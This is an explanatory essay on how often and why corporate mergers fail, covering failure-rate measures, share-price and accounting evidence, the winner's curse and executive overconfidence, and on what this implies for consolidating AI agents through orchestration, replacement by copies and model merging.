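# Why corporate mergers fail, and what that implies for AI agents that consolidate

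## Mergers of companies and of AI agents

A merger joins two companies into one. In most deals, one company (the acquirer) buys the other (the target), but business writers use "merger" for both arrangements. Feldman, a Wharton management professor, and Chunduru, an IBM dealmaker, cite studies in which 70–90% of these deals underperform expectations. The usual explanations are overpayment, clashing cultures, departing staff, poor integration, internal conflict and the difficulty of coordinating a larger company.

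All of that experience comes from organisations made of people. Developers now also combine AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and acting on what they observe. AI consolidation happens when several separately directed agents, or groups of agents, become a single agent or group that acts as a unit. Some problems in corporate mergers plainly depend on human nature, so the corporate record can guide expectations about AI only for problems with other causes.

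### From choosing a target to integration

A company that wants another's product could license it, form a partnership or build its own version instead of buying the company. Quaker Oats bought the drinks brand Snapple for $1.7 billion in 1994 and sold it three years later for $300 million. In Feldman and Chunduru's view, a partnership or licence might have tested whether the two businesses fit together.

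The acquirer then picks a target and carries out due diligence, an inspection of the target's accounts, contracts, legal exposure and computer systems. The inspection can change the price. Verizon learned of undisclosed data breaches late in its inspection of Yahoo and got the price cut by $350 million. The acquirer also estimates the synergy, the extra value the two businesses can produce together, before subtracting the costs of joining them. For example, two retailers might share warehouses, or a drug maker without a sales force might gain one.

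The acquirer then makes a bid. Shareholders rarely sell at the market price, so the acquirer pays a premium, the amount above the target's market value before the bid. The two sides negotiate until they agree. According to Corporate Finance Institute, a training company, the contract specifies whether the acquirer is buying the target's shares or only its assets, the financing details are usually worked out after signing, and then the deal closes.

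Integration is the work of joining two companies' systems, routines, staff and decision rights after a merger closes. Sprint paid $35 billion for Nextel in 2005, but the two companies had incompatible phone networks and their cultures clashed. In 2008 Sprint wrote off nearly $30 billion. However, people identify the causes in cases like this after the merger has failed, and the financial crisis may also have contributed to the write-off.

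Two sums keep the accounting straight:

Combined gain = synergies − all costs of joining and running the two businesses together

Acquirer's gain = combined gain − premium

The premium does not affect the combined gain because it only moves money from the acquirer's shareholders to the target's. A deal can therefore create value while the acquirer loses money on it, as in Tyson Foods' 2014 purchase of Hillshire Brands. After a bidding war with Pilgrim's Pride, Tyson paid $63 a share, about 70% above the price before the bids, which puts that earlier price near $37 and the premium near $26. Analysts cited by Feldman and Chunduru valued Hillshire at closer to $47 a share, including synergies. If that value also accounts for integration costs, the combined gain was about $10 for each Hillshire share, and Tyson lost about $16.

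### Three forms of AI consolidation

Under common control, different AI models keep running but take direction from one controller. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, mainly at the Japanese company Sakana AI, trained a small language model, the Conductor, to direct a pool of much larger ones that included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each problem, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step specifies an instruction in ordinary language, the model that will carry it out, and the earlier answers that model may see. The Conductor learned by trial and error on 960 problems, earning full reward only when the plan's final answer was right. Across seven benchmarks, the arrangement averaged 77.27, against 74.78 for GPT-5, the best single model in the comparison. These averages measure accuracy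 but exclude the price of the extra model calls, so they are evidence of synergy rather than of combined gain.

In replacement by copies, copies of one model take over the work of other models. A company with three vendors' agents in sales, support and billing might drop two of them and use the third for all three jobs. Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, gives a hypothetical example in which the replaced workers are human. Copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers, check every change to its code and answer every customer message. It is already practical to run many processes of one model side by side. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* quotes a claim that doing so in Claude Research, an Anthropic product, cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.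 Those processes divided one job among themselves, though, and did not replace another vendor's agents.

Combining models means putting what several models have learned into one, by further training or by merging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) did this at the Chinese technology company Kuaishou with six specialist models, including one for perception and one for general reasoning. They began with a "student" whose weights were the average of the starting model's and all the specialists'. The student then wrote its own answers, and training moved its choice of each token (a word or piece of a word) towards the relevant specialist's choice. The finished student recovered 97.0% of the specialists' average gain over the starting model, compared with 42.3% for the best method that merged weights without further training.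 The gain itself was modest, as the starting model averaged 70.10 points, the specialists 73.67 and the finished student 73.57.

A common origin made this much easier. All six specialists started from the same saved state of one model, and *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), which describes a similar project, reports that a shared architecture and vocabulary made both the merging and the token-by-token teaching possible. Liang and colleagues' experiment resembles a head office reabsorbing divisions it had set up more than a company buying an unrelated firm.

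A merger of AI companies is different from a consolidation of AI agents. When one AI developer buys another, engineers can still resign, managers still compete for posts and the target's shareholders still collect a premium, so the deal is like any other acquisition. The two firms' models may stay entirely separate afterwards. A company can also consolidate its own agents without buying another firm. It then pays no premium, so all that matters is whether better or cheaper results outweigh the engineering, the computing and the errors between agents.

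### The case for AI organisations without a size limit

Economists have long asked why one giant firm does not produce everything. Frank Knight observed in 1933 that the prospect of monopoly profit gives every firm a reason to keep expanding. Ronald Coase and others answered that firms stop expanding because coordination gets harder as they grow. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, survey later refinements of that answer and remark that the obstacles "seem *intrinsic* to humans but not to AI". For example, people know more than they can put into words, and most dislike work, so someone has to supervise them.

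Wei Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that coordination costs limit how large companies can grow. Large firms have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more output, but coordination costs among people grow faster than headcount and eventually cancel those advantages. Dai then supposed a company whose workers are all AGIs (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any work a person can), each trying to do what the chief executive wants. These workers would not shirk or bluff, and they would not need auditing. Dai concluded that such a company would eliminate "almost all of the internal coordination costs" and could grow much bigger. Considering output alone, he saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not control everything.

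Dai used "internal coordination costs" to mean those caused by differing values. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was preparing a newsletter summary of the post, found the argument compelling on its own assumptions but pressed him on coordination problems with other causes. In Shah's experience of large companies, the trouble was that the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from the company. Perfectly loyal agents might have the same problem, because communicating a full plan takes a lot of work.

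Dai called this "coordination costs that are unrelated to value differences" and suggested a way to avoid them. A company of fully aligned workers could adopt what the economist Robin Hanson calls the "divisions" model, in which each division runs like a separate company and a chief executive steps in only in the rare cases where coordination is worthwhile. Growth would then add almost none of these costs. That is true, but it is a weak case for consolidation, because a group that hardly coordinates also gives up most of its synergies and barely acts as a unit.

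Shah raised a different worry, that divisions inside one company don't face the market separately and so lose the discipline of failing alone. Dai replied that each could keep its own profit-and-loss account and close if it lost money. By the end Shah was more convinced that costs from differing aims are "significantly larger" than the others. Dai, though, still had doubts, because Hanson had written that even perfectly matched values are consistent with quite poor coordination. Dai could not find where Hanson listed the other factors, and got no reply when he asked. Neither man had measurements. They did agree that a collection of AI services, each optimised for its own task, would still have principal–agent problems, the losses that arise when whoever acts on another's behalf has different aims. Much of what falls under common control resembles such a collection.

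Patel's essay goes further than Dai's post by arguing that AI firms could also avoid most of the communication problem. A firm could copy a whole team that works well, including its tacit knowledge, and a central AI could merge with its copies to absorb what they have all seen. Patel writes that the copies would exchange internal numerical representations instead of prose, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He was 25% confident that this roughly describes future AI firms. A footnote also considers the opposite design, in which copies communicate in words, because expressing thoughts in discrete words may force useful compression.

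Patel also stops short of predicting that one firm will absorb the economy. Following the essayist Gwern Branwen, he argues that internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which market profits and losses now supply, and that a company that grows too large risks optimising for something the market does not want. Shah's worry about divisions is similar, but here it applies to the whole firm. Separate accounts help only as long as the prices in them are meaningful, and a firm that trades mostly with itself has fewer outside prices to check them against.

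Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, give the argument a mathematical form. Their model, from Google DeepMind, separates competence, which raises output per worker at every size, from coordination, which governs how output per worker changes as the firm grows. In their worked example the best size for a firm is

m* = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination ability of its members. Competence does not appear in the formula at all. With c at 0.75, their figure for an ordinary specialist, the best size is six. Two firms of six programmers produce 59.5 units between them, and one merged firm of twelve produces 57.2, so the merger destroys value although nobody overpaid or quarrelled. Raise c to 1 and the same equations make the merged firm about 12% more productive than the pair, and no size is too large.

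Imas and colleagues admit that the functional form is a little ad hoc, and say that whether AI will cross that threshold is "an empirical question." The evidence they collect suggests that today's teams of agents still lose a good deal when they work together. Their model does show that smarter agents are not enough, because a more competent workforce with the same coordination ability stops growing at the same size.

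Cheaper coordination also does not necessarily lead to giant firms. Coase's theory compares the cost of organising work inside a firm with the cost of buying it on the market. AI may lower both, and theory alone does not settle which effect will be larger. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that the efficient firm may shrink if agents make it cheap to find prices, negotiate and enforce agreements. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect larger firms, because AI turns local know-how into data that headquarters can own and increases its capacity to use them, though they also discuss conditions that would favour leaving decisions with local managers.

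### A test for each cause of failure

Dai and Patel each assume certain problems away, and their assumptions can be used to classify any cause of merger failure. A problem that would disappear if the agents never resigned or took offence is a human friction. It depends on traits such as pride, attachment, fatigue, slow learning or the freedom to leave. A problem that would remain, but would disappear if all the agents also shared one goal, is a conflict of interest, which can arise between any agents, human or not, whose goals differ. A problem that would still remain is a general coordination problem, which agents with identical goals face because information is dispersed and communication and processing are limited. Assuming lossless communication as well shows how much of that problem comes from poor transmission and how much from limited capacity to use what arrives.

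The test sorts causes, and one symptom can have several. Suppose an acquirer loses the target's best customers because nobody there knows what the old sales team had promised them. The salespeople may have resented the takeover and quit, which is human friction. Perhaps they stayed but guarded their contacts because their bonuses depended on them, which is a conflict of interest. Or perhaps they handed over everything they could, but the handover notes could not capture years of dealings. Even a perfect transcript of those years might not have helped if nobody had time to read it before the customer called. The last two causes are both general coordination costs, and only better communication would fix the incomplete notes.

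Some causes fit more than one category. Imas and colleagues give three reasons why human firms stop growing: people have private career concerns, their attention and memory are finite, and much of their knowledge is tacit, so each handover reduces detailed context to a brief summary. Career concerns are a conflict of interest. Finite attention is a general coordination problem, although the limit is much tighter for a person than for a well-funded data centre. Tacit knowledge is partly a human problem, because people cannot copy their skills to others, and partly a general one, because any agent that cannot pass on everything it knows has to summarise.

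Real AI agents may not meet the conditions of the test. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers cannot be sure what their agents are optimising, so a shared goal must be established case by case. This applies even to copies with identical weights if they work under different instructions. Dai's argument depends on agents having no human frictions or conflicts of interest. Patel's also depends on nearly lossless communication, and even his imagined firm pays for processing. He thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for the central AI alone.

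## How often mergers fail, by four measures

Craninckx and Huyghebaert, in *Can Stock Markets Predict M&A Failure?*, put the failure rate for one group of European mergers at 7%, 38% or 52%, depending on the test they applied. Other writers give figures as high as 90%. The deals and periods differ, but much of the disagreement comes from what each author counts as a failure and whose money they consider.

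### Where "70% to 90%" comes from

The highest failure rates have the weakest support. *The New M&A Playbook* (Christensen, Alton and colleagues, 2011), published in the *Harvard Business Review*, cites "study after study" for a rate between 70% and 90%. It names none of the studies and has no reference list, so it is evidence only that the figure was a common belief in 2011. It also doesn't define failure, beyond remarking that many acquisitions "fall short of expectations". The article uses the figure to introduce its own theory that executives confuse deals that improve the present business with deals that bring in a new business model.

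*Merger Mania vs. Tech Transfer*, a chapter in a management book, quotes a similar range from a firm called Flanagan Consultants, which put the failure rate at 60% to 90%, "depending on the particular time period and industries studied". *Why Most Acquisitions Fail and How to Increase the Success Rate* (Kraemer, 2025) gives 70–75%, and perhaps 90%, citing unnamed "studies".

Consultants who state their test tend to report lower failure rates, and the tests differ. Aberger lists several on a merger-advice website. KPMG found that 83% of 700 mergers failed to create shareholder value. McKinsey found that 61% of acquisition programmes did not earn back their cost of capital, the return that investors could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. Mercer found that 57% of 300 merged companies trailed their industry's average return. The Mercer figure is less bad than it sounds, because about half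 of companies trail the average without merging, or more than half if a few big winners pull the average up. According to Craninckx and Huyghebaert, Pautler's 2003 review of this literature, *The Effects of Mergers and Post-Merger Integration*, covered studies with failure rates from 11% to 65%.

Bain & Company, which sells merger advice, said twenty years ago that 70% of mergers failed. Harvard Business Review's *A Better Approach to Mergers and Acquisitions* (2024) reports that Bain now puts the success rate close to 70%, after looking at two decades in which companies made more than 660,000 acquisitions. The article credits better due diligence, more practice and better integration. However, it doesn't define success, so a reader can't tell how much of the change comes from better mergers and how much from a different definition.

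### Share prices around the announcement

Finance researchers most often judge a merger by how share prices move when the companies announce it. They measure this by the abnormal return, which is a share's actual return minus the return it would have earned if it had followed its usual relation to the market. If a share that usually moves in step with the market falls 2% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is −3%. Craninckx and Huyghebaert estimated the usual relation from 200 earlier trading days, then added up the abnormal returns from the day before the announcement to the day after. For the two companies together, they took an average weighted by market value.

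The target's shareholders do very well on this measure. *Failure and Success in Mergers and Acquisitions* (Renneboog and Vansteenkiste, 2019), a survey of 151 studies, reports typical gains for American targets of 6% in the 1960s and 1970s, about 24% in the 2000s and 29% in the 2010s. Acquirers' returns are close to zero, slightly positive in some periods and slightly negative in others. Targets and acquirers together gained about 1% in the 1990s and 4.5% in the 2010s. The combined percentage is small partly because the typical acquirer is about four times the target's size, so a large percentage gain for the target adds little to the total.

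One deal can therefore count as a failure for the acquirer and a success for both sets of owners together, as with Tyson's purchase of Hillshire. In Chicago Booth's *Forget What You've Read*, the finance professor Steve Kaplan imagines two companies worth $10 billion each that could save $2 billion by merging. If one buys the other for $15 billion, the target's shareholders gain $5 billion and the acquirer's lose $3 billion, because they have paid $15 billion for something worth $12 billion to them. The combined value of the two companies still rises from $20 billion to $22 billion.

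Kaplan argues that journalists look only at the acquirer's share price and so report failures where the economy has gained. His main evidence that most mergers create value is that combined returns at announcement have been positive on average for 30 years. Bruner's *Where M&A Pays and Where It Strays* reaches a similar view from more than 130 studies. Sellers earn large returns, buyers and sellers together earn positive returns, and buyers on their own generally earn about the return their investors require, which means they break even after paying for their capital. That average is consistent with a high failure rate, because half of buyers fall short if their results spread evenly around it.

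Averages can mislead in the other direction too, because a percentage return ignores the size of the company. In *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2003) examined 4,136 American acquisitions from 1998 through 2001. The acquirers' average abnormal return was positive, at 0.69%, yet their shareholders lost $240 billion in total, or 12 cents for every dollar spent on acquisitions. In 87 of the deals, about 2%, the acquirer's shareholders lost more than $1 billion per deal, for a total of $397 billion. The other 4,049 deals produced a gain of $157 billion. In the 2005 journal version, Moeller and colleagues report the same total loss and attribute it to a few acquisitions with negative synergies by companies with extremely high stock valuations.

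The targets' gains did not make up for these losses. Where the target was a listed company, the combined value of the two sides fell by $134 billion over the four years. This weakens Kaplan's claim that positive combined returns mean index fund investors gain. An index fund usually holds companies in proportion to their size, so its investors' returns depend on the total dollar change, which was negative in those years even though most deals were harmless.

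A single success can outweigh many failures in the same way. The data-storage company EMC bought the software maker VMware for $635 million, and by 2011 its stake was worth more than $28 billion, according to Christensen and colleagues. That gain would cover the total loss of more than 40 other purchases of the same size. An investor with 40 such losses and this one success would have a failure rate near 98% and still have made money.

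Little else happens in three days, so the choice of benchmark barely affects announcement returns. But these returns measure what investors expect before anyone has tried to join the two companies, and they also reflect news about the acquirer that has nothing to do with the target. In the 87 worst deals, the acquirer's shareholders lost on average $2.31 for each dollar the company spent. Buying a worthless target would lose them only one dollar per dollar spent. Moeller and colleagues conclude that investors were probably also marking down the acquirer's existing business. Paying with shares can lead investors to do this, since managers have reason to pay that way when they think the shares are overpriced.

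Researchers disagree about whether these first reactions predict the outcome. Kaplan and Michael Weisbach found lower announcement returns for acquisitions that the buyer later sold at a loss. Craninckx and Huyghebaert found the same link for listed targets, but only a weak one for private targets, about which investors know less. They also found that acquirers of listed companies lost about another 2.5% between 20 and 50 days after the announcement, which suggests that investors were still learning about the deal well after the usual three-day window.

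### Long-run share returns

To give the merger time to succeed or fail, researchers compare the acquirer's total return with a benchmark over several years, usually three. One common method subtracts the compound return on a similar company, which stands in for the acquirer without the deal. Craninckx and Huyghebaert matched each acquirer with a company that had a similar market value, ratio of book value to market value, and share performance in the year before the deal.

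Most of these studies find losses for acquirers. Craninckx and Huyghebaert cite an American study of deals from 1955 to 1987 in which acquirers' shareholders lost about 10% over five years. In another, covering 947 deals from 1970 to 1989, the average loss was 6.5%, which was too small to distinguish from chance. In that second study, acquirers that merged by issuing shares lost 23.6% over five years, while those that made cash offers directly to the target's shareholders gained about 30.5%.

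That gap doesn't isolate the effect of paying in shares, because managers may tend to pay in shares when their company is overvalued, in which case the price would have fallen anyway. Renneboog and Vansteenkiste cite research in which Savor and Lu conclude that long-term shareholders of acquirers that paid in stock lost less than they would have without the merger.

Long-run returns are hard to interpret because nobody can observe how the acquirer's shares would have performed without the merger, and the estimate matters more with every year. Renneboog and Vansteenkiste note that the expected three-year return can range from 30% to 65%, depending on the model. An acquirer whose shares rose 50% would beat the low estimate by 20 percentage points and trail the high one by 15. Mergers also come in waves within industries, so a sample of several hundred deals contains fewer independent cases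 than it appears to, and many acquirers make another acquisition within the three years. Once researchers correct for known biases, the losses are often too small to rule out chance. Comparing the winners of close bidding contests with the losers gives a better benchmark, but only for deals that attracted rival bidders.

In 2004 King and colleagues statistically combined the results of 93 studies in a meta-analysis. According to Renneboog and Vansteenkiste, acquirers' long-run returns in these studies were either negative or indistinguishable from zero, and the decline was visible from 22 days after the announcement. King and colleagues concluded that acquisitions, at the very least, do not improve the acquirer's performance. An average return doesn't show how many deals had negative returns, so it can't support the claim that most mergers, perhaps 70% or more, destroy value. A management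 book quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Hard Facts* cites what is evidently the same analysis, covering more than 200,000 mergers, as support for that claim.

### Operating results and productivity

Some researchers judge a merger by the combined company's earnings rather than by share prices. They usually measure profit or cash flow relative to assets and compare it with that of similar companies. Craninckx and Huyghebaert used a method from an earlier study by Gugler and colleagues to estimate what the two companies would have earned without merging. They took each company's earnings before the deal, adjusted them for the later growth and profitability of the median company in its industry, and added the two results. They counted a deal as a failure if actual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation were below this estimate in the second year after completion.

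This measure comes closer to the combined gain than the acquirer's share price does. The premium does not affect the result, because Craninckx and Huyghebaert subtracted from the acquirer's assets whatever it paid above the fair value of what it bought. But their earnings figure probably also leaves out one-off restructuring costs, which are part of the cost of joining two businesses, so a merger could pass the test even if it cost more to carry out than it returned.

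The findings are mixed and depend on the comparison group. A study of the 50 largest American mergers of 1979–1984 found that cash flow improved relative to the industry. Ghosh later found no such improvement in 315 deals when he compared acquirers with companies of similar size and earlier performance. Acquirers tend to be larger and more profitable than the median company in their industry even before a merger, so the industry median is an easy standard to beat. In Britain, a study that allowed for industry, size and earlier performance still found a modest improvement. Among 143 acquisitions by private Belgian companies, between 45% and 60% led to lower profitability.

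The choice of accounting figure can also reverse the result. The economists Ravenscraft and Scherer did the best-known work on this in the late 1980s. Renneboog and Vansteenkiste cite them for the observation that performance after the same mergers may appear to decline when measured by earnings but improve when measured by cash flow. Mergers bring write-downs, restated accounts and special depreciation charges, which reduce reported earnings without any cash leaving the company that year. New chief executives may also shape the accounts to make their predecessors look worse.

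Productivity data avoid some of these problems. Researchers can use American census records of individual plants to calculate how much each plant produces from its labour, materials and equipment before and after a change of owner. Renneboog and Vansteenkiste cite two such studies in which acquirers raised the productivity of the plants they bought, and the plants they kept improved more than the ones they sold. Acquirers may be good at running the plants they keep, or they may keep plants that are already improving.

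Kaplan considers all operating measures unreliable because nobody can say what would have happened without the merger. Others distrust long-run share returns for the same reason. Kaplan's own study of mergers in the 1980s found no consistent improvement in performance or productivity. A magazine writer later cited it as evidence against mergers, although finding no consistent gain is not the same as finding a loss.

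### Write-offs and sales of the acquired business

An acquirer sometimes admits failure in its own accounts. When it pays more than the fair value of the target's separate assets, it records the difference as an asset called goodwill. If the business is later worth less than the accounts show, the acquirer writes off some of the goodwill. Hewlett-Packard bought the software company Autonomy for $11 billion in 2011 and wrote down $8.8 billion the following year, citing accounting misrepresentations at Autonomy. Feldman and Chunduru use the case as an example of poor financial due diligence.

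A write-off shows that the acquirer now values the purchase at less than it paid, which can happen even when the two businesses work well together. If Hewlett-Packard had paid $2 billion for the same company, it might have had nothing to write down. Managers also have some freedom over when to recognise a loss, because the fair values used to assess goodwill are estimates.

Selling the target is a clearer sign that the acquirer has changed its mind, though a company may also sell a business because it has improved it and found a buyer willing to pay more. In 1987 the business strategist Michael Porter counted sales of acquired businesses as failures and reported a rate of about 50%, rising to 74% when the two companies were in different industries. Kaplan and Weisbach traced 271 large American acquisitions made between 1971 and 1982. By the end of 1989 the acquirers had sold about 44% of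 the targets, after a median of seven years. Counting every sale as a failure would give a failure rate of 44%, but only 13% of the 271 ended in what the researchers called an unsuccessful sale, where the acquirer booked a loss or the press blamed poor performance.

Later studies give similar totals. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *M&A Breakups* (2020) describes research in which 46% of 1,365 deals by S&P 500 companies between 1983 and 2010 ended in a break-up. Up to 77% of the break-ups, or about 35% of all the deals, were failures to build a lasting relationship. In *Why Mergers Fail and How to Spot Trouble Early*, Cronqvist and Pély (2026) write that companies eventually undo nearly half of all deals, after ten years on average. They seem to be drawing on the same research, so their figure is probably not independent confirmation.

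Craninckx and Huyghebaert studied deals completed between 1997 and 2006 and checked in May 2008 whether the acquirers had sold their targets, so some had owned them for less than two years. Only 7.2% had sold a majority stake in a listed target. They treat that figure as a lower limit and add that a growing economy may have allowed managers to hold on to bad purchases.

### How far the measures agree

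The European study applied three of these tests to the same deals, so it is more useful than most studies for comparing the tests. It covered 401 acquisitions of listed companies and 372 of private ones, though some calculations used fewer because of missing data.

| Test of failure | Listed targets | Private targets |
|---|---|---|
| Acquirer's shares trailed a matched company's over two years | 51.7% | 50.5% |
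| Earnings fell short of the projection in the second year | 38.4% | 31.4% |
| Acquirer had sold a majority of the target by May 2008 | 7.2% | 3.2% |

The top row is less alarming than it looks, because an acquirer would trail a well-matched company about half the time even if mergers made no difference. The failure rate was almost the same for listed and private targets, but average returns were ten percentage points apart. Relative to the matched companies, an acquirer's shareholders lost an average of 8.24% when its target was listed and gained 2.15% when it was private, though that gain could be chance.

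The share-price and earnings tests agreed on whether a deal had failed for 57.4% of the listed deals for which both were available. This agreement is weak, because two unrelated tests with failure rates of 51.7% and 38.4% would agree on about 50% of deals by chance. Craninckx and Huyghebaert nonetheless call the agreement among their tests considerable. The sizes of the share-price loss and the earnings shortfall had a correlation of only 0.165, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. People Matters' *The mythology of M&A failure* reports that other research also found modest positive correlations between accounting, financial and product-based measures.

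Some of the mismatch is to be expected because the tests measure different things. Share prices reflect what investors expect over the whole life of the business, not just its earnings two years after a merger. An acquirer can also overpay for a target that goes on to perform well. Still, if the tests agree only slightly more often than chance, the failure rate on one is a poor guide to the rate on another.

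### Lev and Gu's 70–75%

A large recent study puts the failure rate at 70–75%, near the bottom of the range that Christensen and colleagues repeated. Lev and Gu (2024), in *We analyzed 40,000 M&A deals over 40 years. Here's why 70-75% fail*, summarise a book based on acquisitions from around the world. They write that most deals failed to meet the stated aims of faster sales growth, lower costs or a steady share price for the buyer. CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2024) lists the criteria as trends in sales and gross margin after the acquisition, share performance, and goodwill write-offs. Gross margin is the part of sales revenue left after the direct cost of what the company sold.

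Neither the article nor the review explains how the criteria combine into a single verdict, and that rule could easily determine the failure rate. Suppose that mergers had no effect and that each deal had an even chance of passing each of four unrelated tests. Then 94% of deals would fail if success required passing all four tests, but only 6% would fail if passing one were enough. The real tests overlap and don't have even odds, so this example doesn't estimate Lev and Gu's error. But a 70–75% failure rate on a combination of tests is compatible with failure rates of 50% or less on each test separately, and it doesn't contradict the finding that buyers and sellers together usually gain.

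Lev and Gu's statistical model uses 43 variables. Failure is more likely when the target is large, weak or in an unrelated industry, when the acquirer pays with more of its own shares, and when the stock market has risen strongly in the year before. These associations are probably more informative than the headline rate, since a test of failure that is too strict for every deal can still rank the deals correctly. In BCG Henderson Institute's interview *The M&A Failure Trap, with Baruch Lev and Feng Gu*, they roughly attributed success 45% to choosing the right target, 20% to the price and 35% to integration.

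Those weights depend on how success is defined. The price an acquirer pays has little direct effect on the merged business's sales growth or gross margin, so price gets less weight when the definition includes those measures.

Lev and Gu also find that the failure rate has risen over time, while Bain reports the opposite. According to the CFA Institute review, premiums and the average write-off have both increased, but Renneboog and Vansteenkiste cite a 2017 study in which the announcement return to acquirers of listed companies improved from −1.08% in 1990–2009 to 1.05% afterwards. The optimistic and pessimistic findings could both be correct for the measures they use, if investors now respond better to acquisition announcements but acquirers write off more later.

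### What predicts the outcome

Because the measures agree so poorly, a predictor deserves more trust if it works on several of them. Renneboog and Vansteenkiste looked for factors with the same effect on announcement returns and on later performance, and many popular candidates failed this test. For example, acquirers of private companies do better than acquirers of listed ones when the deal is announced, but the long-run studies in the survey find the reverse, and the European study contradicts those long-run studies.

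In ECGI's *What Goes Wrong in M&As?*, a summary of their work, Renneboog and Vansteenkiste name three factors consistently linked to short-run and long-run share returns and to operating performance. Acquisitions of related businesses do better than those of unrelated ones, whether researchers define relatedness by industry, products, technology, supply chain or culture. Deals also do better when shareholders intervene by voting or pressing management directly, and when long-term investors monitor the company closely. Companies that make one acquisition after another do worse with each deal.

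The most detailed evidence is on the decline in returns across serial acquisitions. Of 17 studies that measured announcement returns, 14 found them negative or falling, and 7 of the 9 that measured long-run performance found the same pattern. In one American study, acquirers gained 2.74% on announcing a first purchase and 0.52% on the fifth and later ones. In another, shareholders earned 32% more than the benchmark over the three years after a first deal and 9.86% more after a fourth. The later deals in both studies still made money on average, so falling returns do not necessarily mean losses.

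Some of the fall in announcement returns may be harmless. Once investors expect a company to keep buying, its share price already includes part of the expected gain, so each new deal is less of a surprise. But that can't explain why operating results also decline. One study found that operating income as a share of sales rose 1.8 percentage points over the four years after the first deal in a series and fell 0.1 points after later ones.

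Consultants say that practice helps. Bain found that companies making at least one acquisition a year earn double the shareholder returns of companies that rarely or never buy, according to the Harvard Business Review article. Kraemer quotes McKinsey as saying that companies making more than five deals a year grow twice as fast as selective buyers. Neither comparison conflicts with the decline. A company can grow by buying others without becoming more profitable. Strong companies can also afford more acquisitions, so frequent buyers may outperform because they were already strong before their first deal.

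Renneboog and Vansteenkiste discuss three explanations for the decline. Chief executives may become overconfident after early successes, fail to learn from one deal to the next, or buy the best targets first. Most of the evidence supports overconfidence. Researchers classed some chief executives as overconfident based on the way they held on to their own stock options, and those executives' deals had lower announcement returns. Returns also fell after an executive had won an award such as "Manager of the Year". There is some evidence of learning, but mainly among acquirers that were already successful and whose targets resembled one another.

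## Paying too much for the target

An acquirer overpays when the premium exceeds the gain from combining the two companies, as Tyson did when it bought Hillshire. The premium only moves money from the acquirer's owners to the target's, so the merged business may still run well.

The price sometimes affects the business afterwards. An acquirer that borrows to pay a high price has more interest to pay and less money to invest. One that pays in its own shares makes the target's former owners part-owners of the merged company, so they bear some of the loss. Lev and Gu gave price a weight of only 20% in explaining whether mergers succeed, but a high enough price makes any merger a failure for the acquirer's owners.

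### The winner's curse

Bidders have to estimate what a target is worth, and the one with the highest estimate usually wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high. Economists call the resulting loss the winner's curse, and it affects bidders who don't consider that outbidding everyone else suggests their own estimate is too high. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) lists mineral rights, book publication rights and baseball's free agents among the markets where researchers have observed it.

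A simple case shows how large the error can be. Suppose the target is worth the same amount to all n bidders, and each bidder's error is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −a and +a. On average, n random points divide that range into n + 1 equal gaps, each 2a / (n + 1) wide. The highest point lies one gap below the top, so

average error of the highest estimate = a − 2a / (n + 1) = a(n − 1) / (n + 1)

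Suppose a target is worth 100 and five bidders each estimate its value, with independent errors spread evenly between -20 and +20 (a = 20). The highest estimate will be too high by 13.3 on average, so a winner who pays its own estimate will pay about 113 on average.

In most takeover contests, though, bidders raise their offers in turn, and the winner pays only slightly more than the runner-up was willing to pay. The second-highest estimate lies two gaps below the top of the range, so its average error is a(n − 3) / (n + 1). With few bidders, this is much lower than the average error of the highest estimate.

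| Number of bidders | Average price if the winner pays its own estimate | Average price if the winner pays the runner-up's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 106.7 | 93.3 |
| 3 | 110.0 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 113.3 | 106.7 |
| 10 | 116.4 | 112.7 |

When two bidders compete by raising their bids, even a naive winner pays less than the target is worth, on average. The winner's curse is therefore a weak explanation for overpayment in a contest between two companies, unless several others studied the target and dropped out before making a public bid.

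A bidder can avoid the curse by bidding less than its estimate. In the example with five bidders, it would need to bid 13.3 below its estimate to break even when paying its own bid, and lower still to make a profit. The necessary reduction grows with the number of rivals, although more competition tempts people to bid higher. Thaler (1988) pointed out that the curse can't occur if all bidders are rational, but that finding the best bid is difficult. It is even harder in a takeover, where nobody knows exactly how many rivals there are or how large the errors might be.

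The winner's curse also applies only to value that any bidder could obtain. An acquirer with a warehouse next door to the target's may bid more because it can close one of them, and in that case its higher bid isn't a mistake. Most targets offer both kinds of value, so a winning bidder can't easily tell how much of its lead comes from better synergies and how much from optimism.

### Overconfident chief executives

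A bidder can overpay even without a rival. A bid for a listed company normally has to exceed its market price, so an executive who values the target below that price won't bid. Suppose the market price of 100 is correct, the merger would produce no synergies, and executives' errors are again spread evenly from −20 to +20. Half of the executives would drop the idea, and the rest would value the target at 110 on average.

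An executive who understood this would suspect that a high estimate was a mistake. *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers* (Roll, 1986) proposed that executives go ahead because hubris leads them to trust their own valuation over the market's, and so they pay too much.

Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, looked for overconfident chief executives in large American companies between 1980 and 1994. A chief executive's wealth and career already depend heavily on one company, so a cautious executive should exercise stock options well before they expire. Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they held options until the last year before expiry. These executives made more acquisitions than others, especially in unrelated industries. The difference was largest in companies that had plenty of cash or could easily borrow.

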